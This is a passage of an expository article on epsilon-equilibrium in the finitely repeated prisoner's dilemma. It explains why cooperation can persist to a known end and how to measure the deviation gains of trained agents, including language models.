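We can work out how much cooperation this allows. Suppose both players use a cutoff strategy: they play grim trigger up to a chosen round and defect in the last k rounds. The best deviation is to defect in the last cooperative round. It gains T − R and costs nothing later, because the other player was going to defect anyway. Counting the current round, k + 1 rounds remain, so the condition is

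(T − R)/(k + 1) ≤ ε, or k ≥ (T − R)/ε − 1.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the longest cooperation possible with cutoff strategies is:

| Epsilon | Final rounds of defection | Cooperative rounds out of 100 | Cooperative rounds out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 97 | 997 |
| 0.1 | 19 | 81 | 981 |
| 0.05 | 39 | 61 | 961 |
| 0.02 | 99 | 1 | 901 |
| 0.01 | 199 | 0 | 801 |

An epsilon of 0.02 allows cooperation in all 100 rounds under the whole-game average, but only in round 1 under this measure. Players who can agree to finish with one exchange of exploitation do somewhat better, because the last player to cooperate gives up only 1 point. At an epsilon of 0.1, they need 9 final rounds of defection instead of 19.

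The number of final rounds doesn't depend on N, so Radner's conclusion about long-lived cartels holds. With 1,000 rounds and an epsilon of 0.1, each player still averages 2.96 points. This measure also predicts a stretch of defection at the end. Benoît and Krishna count this in favour of models in which players settle for less than the best. They contrast these models with Ariel Rubinstein's proposal to treat a long finite game as endless, which gives little reason to expect late defection.

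But the measure still averages the gain over rounds that the decision doesn't affect. In the 100-round game with an epsilon of 0.1, a player who defects in round 81 gets its 2 extra points immediately, and 19 rounds of mutual defection follow whatever it does. It is hard to see why those 19 rounds should make the 2 points matter less.

### Cooperating by degrees

Setting a limit on the total gain avoids averaging. Benoît and Krishna discuss this version, which they trace to work by Chou and Geanakoplos in 1988. It is the same as the contemporaneous test if there is no discounting and the limit applies after every history. Grim trigger then needs a limit of 2 points in the running example. Benoît and Krishna note that this version has a weakness too, because a loss that is small compared with the whole game's payoff may be large compared with the payoff that remains near the end.

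The limit on totals restricts cooperation much less if players can cooperate by degrees. Chou and Geanakoplos proved that in games with a continuous range of moves and an inefficient equilibrium, any positive limit on the total allows cooperation for most of a sufficiently long game.

Suppose each player can give any amount x between 0 and 1 in each round. A player who gives x loses x points, and the other player gains 3x. If players could give only 0 or 1, the payoffs would be 3, 2, 0 and −1 again. Suppose also that neither player will deviate from the plan to gain 0.001 points or less, and that both give nothing from then on if either gives less than planned.

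In the last round, each player can give 0.001, because withholding it gains only 0.001. In the round before, each can give 0.003. A player who withholds that amount saves 0.003 but loses a net 0.002 in the last round, which leaves a gain of 0.001. The amount can keep tripling with each earlier round, to 0.009 in the third round from the end and 0.729 in the seventh. In every round before that, both players can give the full amount. In a 100-round game they cooperate fully for 93 rounds, although neither can gain more than 0.001 points in total by deviating.

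The objection to treating a small average gain as a small incentive is strongest when players must either cooperate fully or defect, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Radner's firms choose quantities instead, so they could wind down a cartel gradually.

### After somebody defects

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat have the same epsilon when 2R ≥ T + S, but that epsilon covers only deviations from uninterrupted cooperation. The two strategies differ greatly after a defection.

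Grim trigger's permanent punishment is an exact equilibrium of the remaining rounds, so neither player can gain anything by changing strategy alone.

Two tit-for-tat players fall into alternating retaliation after a mistaken defection. Suppose Ann makes that mistake in round 1 of 100. In round 2, Bob copies her defection while Ann copies his earlier cooperation. They then swap moves every round until the end. With the running payoffs, each alternates between 5 and 0 points, which averages 2.5 instead of 3, so each loses about 0.5 points a round.

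Either player could end this by cooperating when tit-for-tat requires defection. If Bob retaliates as the strategy requires, he gets 250 points from rounds 2 to 100. If he ignores Ann's mistake, cooperates through round 99 and defects in round 100, he gets 299, a gain of 49. Ann can gain 51 points by accepting Bob's retaliation in round 2, then cooperating through round 99 and defecting in round 100.

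The loss is larger if both players defect by mistake in round 1. Tit-for-tat then keeps both defecting to the end, and each earns 99 more points. A player who instead cooperates from round 2 to round 99 and defects in round 100 earns 296, a gain of 197 points, or 1.97 per round over the whole game. Tit-for-tat is therefore an epsilon-equilibrium at an epsilon of 0.02, but it is a perfect epsilon-equilibrium only if epsilon is at least 1.97, even when gains are leniently averaged over the whole game.

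This problem also arises in endless games. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out exactly when two tit-for-tat players are in subgame perfect equilibrium. They found the result so sensitive to the discount factor that it seemed to rule out such strategies as reasonable solutions. Game Theory 101's *Tit-for-Tat Isn't Subgame Perfect* likewise describes a single discount factor at which the equilibrium holds.

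With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, that discount factor is exactly 1/3. Less patient players prefer to defect first, and more patient players prefer to forgive. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, no discount factor works, because players keep cooperating only if it is at least 2/3, but after mutual defection they keep defecting only if it is at most 1/4.

Mild punishment can avoid this failure. Under the forgiving strategy that Parilina and colleagues study, both players return to cooperation at the same time, so retaliation doesn't provoke more retaliation. Parilina and colleagues check histories with no defection, one, and two or more, and in every case the most a player can gain is the T − R available in the last round.

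All of this matters only if a player departs from the planned moves. If each player makes the wrong move 1 percent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 rounds is 87 percent. Grim trigger has the smaller epsilon, but after one mistake by one player, both players get 1 point a round under grim trigger and about 2.5 under tit-for-tat. Grim trigger passes the test because neither player can then get more than 1 point a round by changing only their own moves.

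### Payoffs known only roughly

Over 100 rounds, an error of 1 point in a total of 300 is enough to make grim trigger an exact equilibrium, and an error that small seems easy to overlook.

But the full one-point error has to fall in the last round. To stop a player from defecting in that round, we must raise the payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 4 and lower the temptation payoff from 5 to 4. If we instead spread the error evenly, changing each round's payoffs by up to 0.01, defection is still the better move in every round and cooperation unravels as before. An observer may well doubt that a player prefers the temptation payoff of 5 to the cooperation payoff of 3, for example because the player dislikes betraying a partner. That doubt is about what the player wants, and it would be just as serious in a one-round game.

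Mailath and colleagues prove a general version of this. A pair of pure strategies is a contemporaneous perfect ε-equilibrium exactly when it is a subgame perfect equilibrium of some game whose payoffs in each round are within ε/2 of the original ones. But with discounting, a pair can be an ex ante perfect ε-equilibrium for a small ε without being a subgame perfect equilibrium of any game with nearly the same payoffs.

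An analyst can't study only exact equilibria and assume that small errors in the payoffs don't matter. Suppose the analyst's model has a single player choosing between an option worth 0 and one worth −ε. The only exact equilibrium is to choose the first. If both options are actually worth 0, choosing the second is also an equilibrium, and the analyst would have missed it however small ε was.

### Long games and endless games

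Another argument for the ex ante view is that it makes a very long game resemble an endless one. In *Subgame–Perfect Equilibria of Finite– and Infinite–Horizon Games* (1983, reprinted 2008), Fudenberg and Levine proved that the subgame perfect equilibria of an endless game are limits of epsilon-equilibria of shortened versions, as the versions get longer and epsilon gets smaller. The proof requires payoffs in the distant future to have little effect on a player's total, which is true if the payoffs are bounded and players discount them.

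Grim trigger, for example, is an exact equilibrium of the endless prisoner's dilemma if players are patient enough. In the N-round version, it needs an ex ante epsilon of at least δᴺ⁻¹(T − R), which approaches zero as N grows. With payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 and a discount factor of 0.95, the minimum is 0.0062 for 100 rounds and 0.00004 for 200. If epsilon is below this minimum, constant defection is the only pure-strategy equilibrium left.

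Mailath and colleagues point out that contemporaneous epsilon-equilibria do not have this property. For a small epsilon, every finite version of the game allows only defection, but the endless game allows cooperation. A player who evaluates the whole game at the start sees hardly any difference between a very long game and an endless one. But if the player reconsiders in each round, the difference matters, because only the finite game has a last round.

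The limit result is mainly a tool for finding equilibria, and it doesn't depend on players tolerating small losses. In *Limit Games and Limit Equilibria*, Fudenberg and Levine (1986) extended the approach by giving a necessary and sufficient condition for equilibria to arise as limits of epsilon-equilibria in games with fewer strategies. They recommended the approach because these smaller games are often easier to analyse.

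### Choosing a whole strategy at once

The whole-game view fits best if a player chooses a complete strategy before round 1 and can't revise it. The player then chooses between a plan worth 300 points and one worth 302, and never faces a later choice between 3 points and 5. Mailath and colleagues accept that irrevocable choices would justify valuing strategies ex ante, but they see little reason to require perfection in that case, since nobody will reconsider after an unexpected move.

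A fixed plan can still include defection in round 100, so we need a reason why the player would forgo the 2 points it gains. One possibility is that finding or using a better strategy takes effort, which we can count as lost points. If the effort is needed only once, the player should compare it with the total gain, so it deters last-round defection only if it exceeds 2 points, however long the game is. Dividing the gain by N makes sense if the effort recurs in every round. Suppose a player has to keep count of the rounds to know when to defect, and counting loses them 0.03 points a round. Over 100 rounds they lose 3 points, more than the defection gains, but over 10 rounds they lose only 0.3.

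A player that can work out all the payoffs has no obvious reason to choose anything less than the best one. Mailath and colleagues note that the calculations needed to check that a strategy is within epsilon of a best response also reveal the best response. Such a player should also foresee that the other will want to defect near the end. As an alternative, Mailath and colleagues consider that players might miscalculate payoffs by random amounts and then choose what looks best, but they doubt such players would carry out backward induction without mistakes.

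They find an ex ante measure more natural for players who don't calculate. An evolutionary process might keep strategies that earn high payoffs and discard those that earn less, or players might copy others who appear to be doing well. Both processes would respond mainly to payoffs from the whole game. Random variation could hide a difference as small as 302 against 300, and if selection acts more strongly on large differences, it could take a very long time to remove the last small inefficiency. Last-round defection would then still have an advantage, but it might spread too slowly for an observer to notice.

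## What else could keep cooperation going to a known end?

Epsilon-equilibrium explains cooperation by assuming that players accept a small loss. Other explanations assume that every player optimises exactly, but change what the players know about each other or about the length of the game, which strategies they can use, or how they value the outcomes.

### A chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player

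Suppose Ann is selfish and Bob probably is too, but there is a probability q that he simply plays tit-for-tat. Ann can test him by cooperating until he defects and then defecting for good. She defects in the last round in any case. If Bob plays tit-for-tat, she earns 3N + 2 points this way, compared with N + 4 from constant defection. If he always defects, the test costs her 1 point in the first round. It is therefore better than constant defection when

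q(2N − 2) > 1 − q, that is, when q > 1/(2N − 1).

This threshold is about 5 percent for 10 rounds and 0.5 percent for 100, so even a slight doubt about Bob can mean that constant defection is no longer Ann's best response.

A selfish Bob then has a reason to cooperate. If he defects in round 1 of 100, he reveals that he is selfish, both players defect from then on, and he finishes with 104 points. If he imitates tit-for-tat through round 98 and defects in round 99, he finishes with 300.

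Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) turned this idea into an exact equilibrium in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. The players in their model choose the best move at every point, given their beliefs, and update those beliefs from what the other player does. Play near the end is complicated, and they don't describe it in full. But they prove an upper limit on the number of rounds in which either player defects, and this limit depends on q and the payoffs but not on N.

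The limit exists because Bob's gain from giving himself away is fixed, while his gain from imitating tit-for-tat grows with the number of rounds left:

- **If Bob defects unprovoked**, Ann knows he is selfish, and backward induction applies to the rest of the game. He can finish at most 4 points above what mutual defection would have paid him, by getting 5 points once instead of 1.
- **If Bob keeps imitating tit-for-tat**, he finishes at most 5 points behind Ann. She can expect at least 2qn − 1 points more than mutual defection would pay over the next n rounds, because she can always run her test. Bob's own expected advantage therefore also rises by at least about 2q points for each round that remains.

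By Kreps and colleagues' calculation, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, Bob imitates tit-for-tat whenever more than 2 + 6/q rounds remain. The threshold is 62 rounds if q is 10 percent and 602 if q is 1 percent.

Until then Bob in effect plays tit-for-tat against Ann, and each time she defects she loses at least 1 point. In some equilibria she still defects early, because Bob's behaviour near the end may depend on it. But only a fixed number of points is at stake near the end, so only a fixed number of early defections can be worthwhile for her, and each provokes one from Bob. If q is 10 percent, somebody defects in at most 330 rounds, whether the game lasts 1,000 rounds or a million. If we exclude equilibria that are worse for both players than some other equilibrium, all the defection falls in the last 63 rounds. Kreps and colleagues say that these limits are loose, so defection may start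 much later.

Ann may even know that Bob is selfish. As long as Bob isn't sure that she knows, he keeps pretending otherwise, and she goes along with it because she gains too. But only some kinds of doubt sustain cooperation. If Ann thought that Bob might cooperate unconditionally, she would have more reason to defect.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the model in an experiment and judged it a good predictor. The model assumes that tit-for-tat players exist. In *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation*, Guttman tries to explain where they come from, using an evolutionary model that also includes rational players.

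### Strategies too simple to count the rounds

A player who can't tell which round is last can't defect only in that round. Neyman (1985), in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, formalized this by modeling the players as finite automata.

A finite automaton is a simple model of a computer. It has a fixed number of states and starts in one of them. Each state specifies a move, and the next state depends on the current one and the other player's move. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger need two states each, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

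Suppose the game has 10 rounds, Bob uses grim trigger, and Ann must choose an automaton with at most nine states. While Bob cooperates, her automaton receives the same input in every round, so each state always leads to the same next state. With only nine states for 10 rounds, some state must recur, and from then on the automaton cycles, so by round 10 it is in a state it has already been in. If it defects in round 10, it must also have defected earlier.

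Ann's automaton can first defect no later than round 9. If it defects then, she gets 24 + 5 + 1 = 30 points, the same as if she had cooperated throughout. Earlier defection scores less, so two grim-trigger players are in exact equilibrium. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) states the condition as at least two states and fewer than N. With other payoffs the upper limit on states may have to be lower, because defecting in round N − 1 scores more than cooperating throughout if T − R is greater than R − P.

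Tit-for-tat needs a tighter limit on the number of states, even with the running payoffs. An automaton with five states can defect in every fifth round, whatever Bob does. Against tit-for-tat, it loses 1 point by defecting in round 5 and gains 2 by defecting in round 10, for a total of 31. An automaton with four states or fewer can't gain, because it can defect in round 10 only if it has already defected at least twice.

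Neyman's theorem also covers automata large enough to count to N. *Computer Science and Game Theory* gives the range as N^(1/k) to N^k states, for some number k. If mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points per round, there is an equilibrium in which each player averages more than 3 − 1/k. With k = 3 and 1,000 rounds, the range would run from 10 states to a billion. However, the theorem holds only for sufficiently long games, as Neyman makes clear in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*. Once both automata have at least 2^(N−1) states, which is 512 for a 10-round game, the only equilibrium outcome is defection in every round.

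The equilibria for large automata are implausible as a description of people. *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008) objects that their strategies are complex and need a lot of memory. Small automata are more relevant to learned agents.

A policy that receives only the last few moves and no round number has the same input in round 50 as in round 100, if both players have been cooperating. It must therefore cooperate with the same probability in both rounds. Seven (2026), in *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games*, studies players restricted in this way, who follow grim trigger with one fixed probability in every round. Two players who always follow it are in exact equilibrium when

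(N − 1)(R − P) ≥ 2(T − R).

If a player departs from grim trigger only rarely, the first departure is about equally likely to come in any round, so an average of (N − 1)/2 rounds of punishment follow. With the running payoffs, the condition holds for any game of three rounds or more. In a 10-round game, the player gains 2 points from a first defection but loses 9 on average to the punishment.

An agent that isn't given the round number can sometimes still keep track of it. A recurrent network carries an internal state from one round to the next and may learn to count, and a language model can count the rounds in a full transcript. *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that players can also get around the limit if they have unlimited memory and time to prepare. They can write down a strategy for every possible N and select the right one when they learn N.

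A clock is valuable only because the game has a known end. Jones and Zhang (2004) proved in *Rationality and bounded information in repeated games* that in an endless game, if the other player responds only to the last few rounds, some best response also uses only those rounds, so a longer memory brings no advantage. But in the 100-round game, a clock adds 2 points to a player's score against grim trigger.

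Exact equilibrium can still include a lot of cooperation if only one player keeps track of the rounds. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008), using memory lowers a player's payoff. However small this penalty is, both players using tit-for-tat is an exact equilibrium if the game is long enough. If only one player faces the penalty, that player keeps to tit-for-tat, while the other cooperates until the last round and then defects. Cooperation doesn't unravel any further, because defecting first isn't worth the penalty for the memory needed to count rounds.

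### Not quite knowing when the game ends

Backward induction requires N to be common knowledge, meaning that both players know N, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in Repeated Games*, proved that an exponentially small departure from common knowledge is enough to allow cooperation in equilibrium.

In his construction the players always know N to within a fixed margin, and almost always know it exactly. Each also usually knows that the other knows it, that the other knows they know it, and so on, for a number of levels that grows with the length of the game. If they know N exactly with 99 percent probability, a 1,000-round game gives about ten levels. Because the number of levels is finite, there is still room for doubt.

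*Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012) reports an experiment with a simpler version. One player received the true length of the game and the other received a number five lower, but neither knew which they had.

Suppose Ann's number is 20 and Bob's is 25, so the game has 25 rounds. When it continues past round 20, Ann learns that the last round is 25. Bob still thinks that the game may last 30 rounds. Suppose both use grim trigger, except that a player who knows for certain that the current round is the last defects in it. We can check the decisions near the end with the running payoffs, if Bob considers both lengths equally likely:

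- **Ann in round 24.** If she cooperates now and defects in round 25, she gets 3 + 5 = 8 points. If she defects now, she gets 5 + 1 = 6.
- **Bob in round 24.** If the game ends at 25, he gains 3 points by defecting now, because he gets 5 + 1 instead of 3 + 0. If it ends at 30, he loses 12 points.
- **Bob in round 25.** If this is the last round, Ann defects and he loses 1 point by cooperating. If the game goes on to 30, cooperating now is worth 10 points more to him than defecting.

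Bob therefore cooperates in both rounds, and Ann cooperates until the last one. The plan works as long as Bob thinks there is at least a one in five chance that the game will continue past 25. In the experiment, many players cooperated beyond the number they had received, although constant defection is also an equilibrium.

Neither player in this example thinks the game could last more than 30 rounds. But Bob thinks the other player's number might be 30, and a player with that number would consider 35 rounds possible. The players' beliefs about each other's beliefs therefore put no upper limit on the game's length. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, note that Neyman's construction likewise needs some chance, however small, of a game of any length. If it were common knowledge that the game couldn't go past round 100, backward induction would apply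 again.

*Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) considers two partners who each know privately when they will leave. The game ends when either does. With stage payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 and independent leaving dates, cooperation can last until the final round whenever the chance that both partners stay for another round is at least one third. In that final round, the partner who is leaving defects, while the other usually still cooperates because they don't know the game is ending.

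Cooperation becomes harder if the partners may share a leaving date. With these payoffs, trigger strategies like those in the signal example fail once the chance of a shared date reaches one half. Salmi shows that other strategies still allow almost full cooperation in long games, as long as a shared date is not certain. In these strategies, partners start to randomise as their own dates approach.

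### Preferring to cooperate

The points in the table may not capture everything a player cares about. Suppose Ann and Bob each value mutual cooperation at an extra g points, because they like being treated well or dislike betraying a partner. Cooperating with a cooperator is then worth 3 + g, while defecting against one is still worth 5. If g is more than 2, neither gains by defecting against a cooperator in the last round, so the backward induction argument fails at its first step. Cooperation is then an equilibrium in a game of any length, even one round.

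Mutual defection is an equilibrium too, because a player who expects the other to defect gets 1 point by defecting and 0 by cooperating. But if Ann values each of Bob's points at least two thirds as much as one of her own, cooperating is at least as good for her as defecting, whatever he does.

In Milchtaich and Weiss's model, players come to care about each other by cooperating, and each round of mutual cooperation shifts some of a player's concern from its own payoff to the average of both players' payoffs. If the weight on a player's own payoff falls by 10 percent with each cooperative round, both players in a 16-round game are still just selfish enough to gain by defecting in the last round. In a game of 17 rounds or more, neither is, and full cooperation is an exact equilibrium. Defecting in the middle of the game doesn't pay either, because the other player goes back to defecting and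 both lose the benefit of cooperating in the remaining rounds.

A preference that only a few players have can also affect how the others play. Kreps and colleagues describe a second model, in which each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation. Selfish players can then cooperate until the last few rounds, as in the tit-for-tat model. But both players must be unsure about each other. If it is common knowledge that one of them is selfish, the only equilibrium is constant defection. Even when both are unsure, cooperation is only one of the possible equilibria.

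Training might give a language model something like a preference for cooperating. So if it cooperates in the last round, we can't conclude that it overlooked the 2 points.

### Telling the explanations apart

Several of these explanations may hold at once. Skyrms (2022), in *The Social Contract, the Game of Life*, discusses limited reasoning, epsilon-equilibrium and doubt about the other player as three compatible ways of adding realism to a finite game. Some also overlap, since *Game Theory with Costly Computation* shows that any epsilon-equilibrium becomes an exact one if switching strategies reduces a player's payoff by slightly more than epsilon. A large enough penalty for switching could explain almost any behaviour, so this explanation is useful only if we can measure the penalty separately.

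We can still distinguish the explanations by changing the game. Suppose we raise the temptation payoff from 4 to 5 and lengthen the game from 50 rounds to 100. The gain from defecting in the last round, averaged over all rounds, (T − R)/N, stays at 0.02, so players with a fixed tolerance for average losses should behave as before. Players who value mutual cooperation at an extra 1.5 points should cooperate in the last round of the original game but defect in the last round of the new one.

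Another test is to give the agent a clock that shows the round number. If it cooperates in the last round only because it can't identify that round, it should then start to defect there. If it prefers to cooperate or tolerates the loss from cooperating, the clock should make no difference.

The table assumes that players reach a cooperative equilibrium where one exists. The epsilon account has two rows because averaging over the whole game and averaging over the remaining rounds lead to different predictions.

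| Explanation | Last round | Longer game | Higher temptation payoff, T | Agent given a clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerance for a small loss, averaged over the whole game | Cooperation if (T − R)/N is within the tolerance | Last-round cooperation becomes easier | Last-round cooperation needs a higher tolerance or a longer game | No change if the tolerance stays the same |
| Tolerance for a small loss, averaged over the remaining rounds | Defection, unless the tolerance is at least T − R | The final stretch of defection keeps the same length | The final stretch gets longer | No change if the agent could already time its defection |
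| Doubt about the other player | Selfish players defect; real tit-for-tat players may cooperate | Defection takes up a shrinking share of the game | Defection may start earlier | No change, because the players already know the round |
| Strategies too simple to count | Cooperation, as in earlier rounds | Cooperation becomes easier, because counting to N takes more memory | Little change under grim trigger until early defection pays | Defection begins in the last round |
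| Doubt about the horizon | A player who knows it is the last round defects; one who doesn't may cooperate | Defection stays close to the end | Cooperation needs a stronger belief that the game will continue | No change from counting rounds; announcing N publicly ends cooperation |
| Preference for cooperating | Cooperation if the preference is worth more than T − R | No change, unless the preference grows with cooperation | Defection once T − R exceeds the value of the preference | No change |

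## How can the epsilon of a trained agent be measured?

We can derive epsilon for grim trigger or tit-for-tat from the strategy's rules. A trained agent has a policy that maps what it has observed to a move or a probability of each move, and we may not be able to state that policy as a short rule. To measure the deviation gain of one player, Ann, we keep Bob's policy fixed, find the strategy that earns the most against it, and subtract what Ann earns now from what that strategy earns. We do the same for Bob, and the larger of the two gains is the pair's epsilon.

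### Working backwards against a memory-one strategy

The calculation is exact if Bob uses a memory-one strategy, meaning that his move depends only on the previous round's outcome. Five probabilities describe such a strategy completely: the chance of cooperating in round 1, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes.

As in an endless game, Ann gains nothing by remembering more past moves than Bob does, a result that *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (2019) credits to Press and Dyson. But when the last round is known, she also needs to know the round number.

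Her best response therefore depends on only two things, the last outcome and the number of rounds left. Dynamic programming finds it by solving the last round first and then working backwards. Let W(n, s) be the most Ann can expect from the last n rounds if the previous outcome was s, and let p(s) be the probability that Bob cooperates after s. If Ann cooperates, she can expect

p(s) × [R + W(n − 1, both cooperated)] + (1 − p(s)) × [S + W(n − 1, Bob exploited Ann)].

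If she defects, she can expect

p(s) × [T + W(n − 1, Ann exploited Bob)] + (1 − p(s)) × [P + W(n − 1, both defected)].

W(n, s) is the larger of the two, and W(0, s) is zero because no rounds remain. In a 10-round game, the first round has one starting situation and each of the other nine can follow any of four outcomes, so we need only 37 comparisons.

The method also works for longer memories. *Pure Strategy Best Responses to Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games* (2019) treats the last k outcomes as the situation, which gives 4ᵏ possibilities, or 1,024 for a memory of five rounds. The method also works when Bob's probabilities change from round to round. *Finite-horizon Approximations and Episodic Equilibrium for Stochastic Games* (Sayin, 2023) uses the same backward calculation for an opponent whose play depends on the stage of a fixed-length episode.

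### A worked example

Suppose Bob defects if he cooperated and Ann defected in the previous round, and cooperates otherwise, including in round 1. This strategy differs from tit-for-tat only after mutual defection, when Bob cooperates again.

The four outcomes reduce to two situations, because Bob is either about to cooperate or about to defect. If he is about to defect, Ann should defect too. She gets 1 point instead of 0, and he cooperates in the next round either way. If he is about to cooperate, she has to compare her two moves:

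| Rounds left | Bob about to cooperate: Ann cooperates | Bob about to cooperate: Ann defects | Bob about to defect: Ann's best total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 + 5 = 8 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 3 | 3 + 8 = 11 | 5 + 6 = 11 | 1 + 8 = 9 |
| 4 | 3 + 11 = 14 | 5 + 9 = 14 | 1 + 11 = 12 |
| 10 | 3 + 29 = 32 | 5 + 27 = 32 | 1 + 29 = 30 |

Ann's best total over 10 rounds is 32 points. If she used the same strategy as Bob, both would cooperate throughout and get 30 each. So she gains 2 points by deviating, or 0.2 a round, the same as against grim trigger.

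The ties in the table show that Ann has more than one best response. She earns 32 points if she cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, which leaves Bob with 27. She also earns 32 if she defects in rounds 1 to 8, cooperates in round 9 and defects in round 10, but this leaves Bob with 7. So even when Ann would gain little by deviating, Bob could lose a lot if she did.

The ties arise because two defections in a row earn 5 + 1 points, the same as two rounds of mutual cooperation. With other payoffs, repeated defection can earn more than cooperation. In the Friedman and Oprea game with payoffs of 18, 10, 8 and 0, Ann gains 6 points each time she defects twice in a row instead of cooperating. Over eight rounds she can earn 106 points instead of 80, so epsilon is 3.25, compared with 1 for grim trigger.

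Now suppose that the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 again, but each round is the last with probability 0.01. Since the situation is the same whenever Bob is about to cooperate, we can find the value V of constant defection from

V = 5 + 0.99 × 1 + 0.99² × V.

This gives Ann about 301.0 points, compared with 300 for constant cooperation. The game lasts 100 rounds on average, so she gains about 0.01 points a round. She gains because she gets the 5 points before the 1 point, and the game may end between them.

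In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) obtained this strategy from a language model. They class it as a Nash equilibrium of the endless game but not of the game with a 1 percent chance of stopping, where a player can gain about 1 point in 300 by switching to another strategy.

The result is only as accurate as the estimated probabilities we put in. If an agent cooperates all 50 times we test it after mutual cooperation, its true defection rate there could still be almost 6 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The method also assumes that the agent ignores everything before the previous round. A language model that sees a full transcript may behave differently from one that sees only the previous round's outcome.

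### Neural policies

A neural policy may respond to the whole history, but we can still find its deviation gain exactly if the game is short. For small card games, Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, query the trained network in every situation a player could face and then compute the best response backwards through the full game. In a 10-round prisoner's dilemma, an agent that never randomises can face 1,023 different situations, depending on what the other player has done so far. With 20 rounds there are about a million, and with 100 rounds there are far too many to query.

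For longer games, researchers train a best response instead:

1. Let the two trained agents play each other many times without further learning, and record each agent's average return, meaning its total payoff per game.
2. Keep Bob's policy frozen and train a new agent in Ann's place to earn as much as possible.
3. Stop training the new agent, let it play Bob in fresh games, and subtract Ann's original return from its average return.
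4. Repeat the procedure with Ann frozen and a new agent in Bob's place.

Freezing Bob makes this an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Because he no longer adapts, the learner can treat his moves as part of its environment, as *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) explains. If the positions differ, as they do in the bluffing game of *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), each needs its own learner.

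Game researchers call the result exploitability. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the average of the players' deviation gains, and NashConv as their sum. Epsilon differs from both because it is the largest gain. In the 20-round example of Parilina and colleagues, one player can gain 0.3 a round by deviating and the other 0.05, so NashConv is 0.35, exploitability is 0.175 and epsilon is 0.3.

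Timbers and colleagues study zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The two players' original returns therefore cancel, and NashConv is the sum of their best-response returns. In the prisoner's dilemma the original returns don't cancel, so we have to measure them separately. The word "exploitability" can also mislead here, because a deviation that benefits Ann may benefit Bob too, as alternating between defection and cooperation does against tit-for-tat when the temptation payoff is 7.

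### Why training gives only a lower bound

The true deviation gain is the most that any strategy could add to Ann's payoff. Training finds one strategy, which can't earn more than the best one, so the measured gain is a lower bound on the true gain, apart from sampling error. A large measured gain shows that a pair is far from equilibrium, but a small one may only mean that training missed a better strategy.

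Timbers and colleagues tested how much of the possible gain a learner misses in games where they knew the exact amount. Their neural learners found 94 to 97 percent of NashConv in Liar's Dice and 86 to 93 percent in a small poker game. In a larger poker game, the learner found 99 percent of the possible gain against a random player, while a hand-written poker heuristic found 65 percent. Against a player that always calls, the learner found 69 percent and the heuristic 99 percent, so neither method was reliably better.

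Epsilon is hard to measure in near-equilibrium cooperation because the whole gain from deviating may depend on one move. Suppose a learner starts by cooperating and tries defection at random in 1 percent of rounds. When it plays 100-round games against grim trigger, its first defection comes in the last round in only about 37 of every 10,000 games. Earlier defections are much more common and lead to punishment, so the learner may learn never to defect. Its measured gain is then zero, and grim trigger appears to be an exact equilibrium.

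We can partly guard against this with theory. If both agents cooperate in the last round, the true gain is at least T − R, so a search that finds less than 2 points in the running example has failed. We can also test hand-written deviations, such as defecting only at the end or in every other round, and keep the largest gain found by any method.

The learner must also be able to tell which round it is in, so that it can defect only at the end. Results from a learner that can't tell may be useful, but they measure how stable the pair is against other agents with the same limitation, not the epsilon of the game with a known end.

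### Search effort, seeds and noise

A longer search can find a larger gain, so estimates are comparable only if the searches were equally thorough. In two games too large for an exact calculation, Holeček and Lisý train ten learners in each position for 3,000 updates, evaluate each over 100,000 games and keep the highest return. The learners differ only in their random seeds, which determine their starting weights and random choices.

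Taking the highest return among the learners gives a tighter lower bound than averaging their returns. For one agent, Holeček and Lisý estimated NashConv at 0.168 using the best learner in each position and 0.093 using the average. They also check for learners that earn less than the agent they replaced. Ann's true gain is never negative, because she can always keep her own strategy, so a negative estimate means that the search did not find her best response.

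*Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) uses three different learning methods to search for a best response, and the two weaker ones recover at least 94 percent of what the strongest finds. This agreement is reassuring, but all three could still miss the same rare deviation.

Random variation in the returns can hide a small gain or create a false one. If each agent's total over 100 rounds has a standard deviation of 20 points across games, measuring a 2-point gain with a margin of error of about 2 points requires roughly 800 games with the original agent and 800 with the learner.

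Choosing the best of several learners makes false gains more likely. If ten learners have no real advantage and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point, the highest estimated gain will average about 1.5 points. We can avoid this by choosing the learner in one set of games and measuring its return in another.

The agents we are testing also vary between training runs, and for them we shouldn't keep only the best run. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* that two of eight runs of their cooperative training method ended in greedy play. Suppose that six of eight pairs in a 10-round game cooperate with an epsilon of 0.2, while the other two always defect and have an epsilon of zero. The average epsilon falls to 0.15 because two pairs don't cooperate. We therefore need to report epsilon for each run, together with the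 rate of cooperation.

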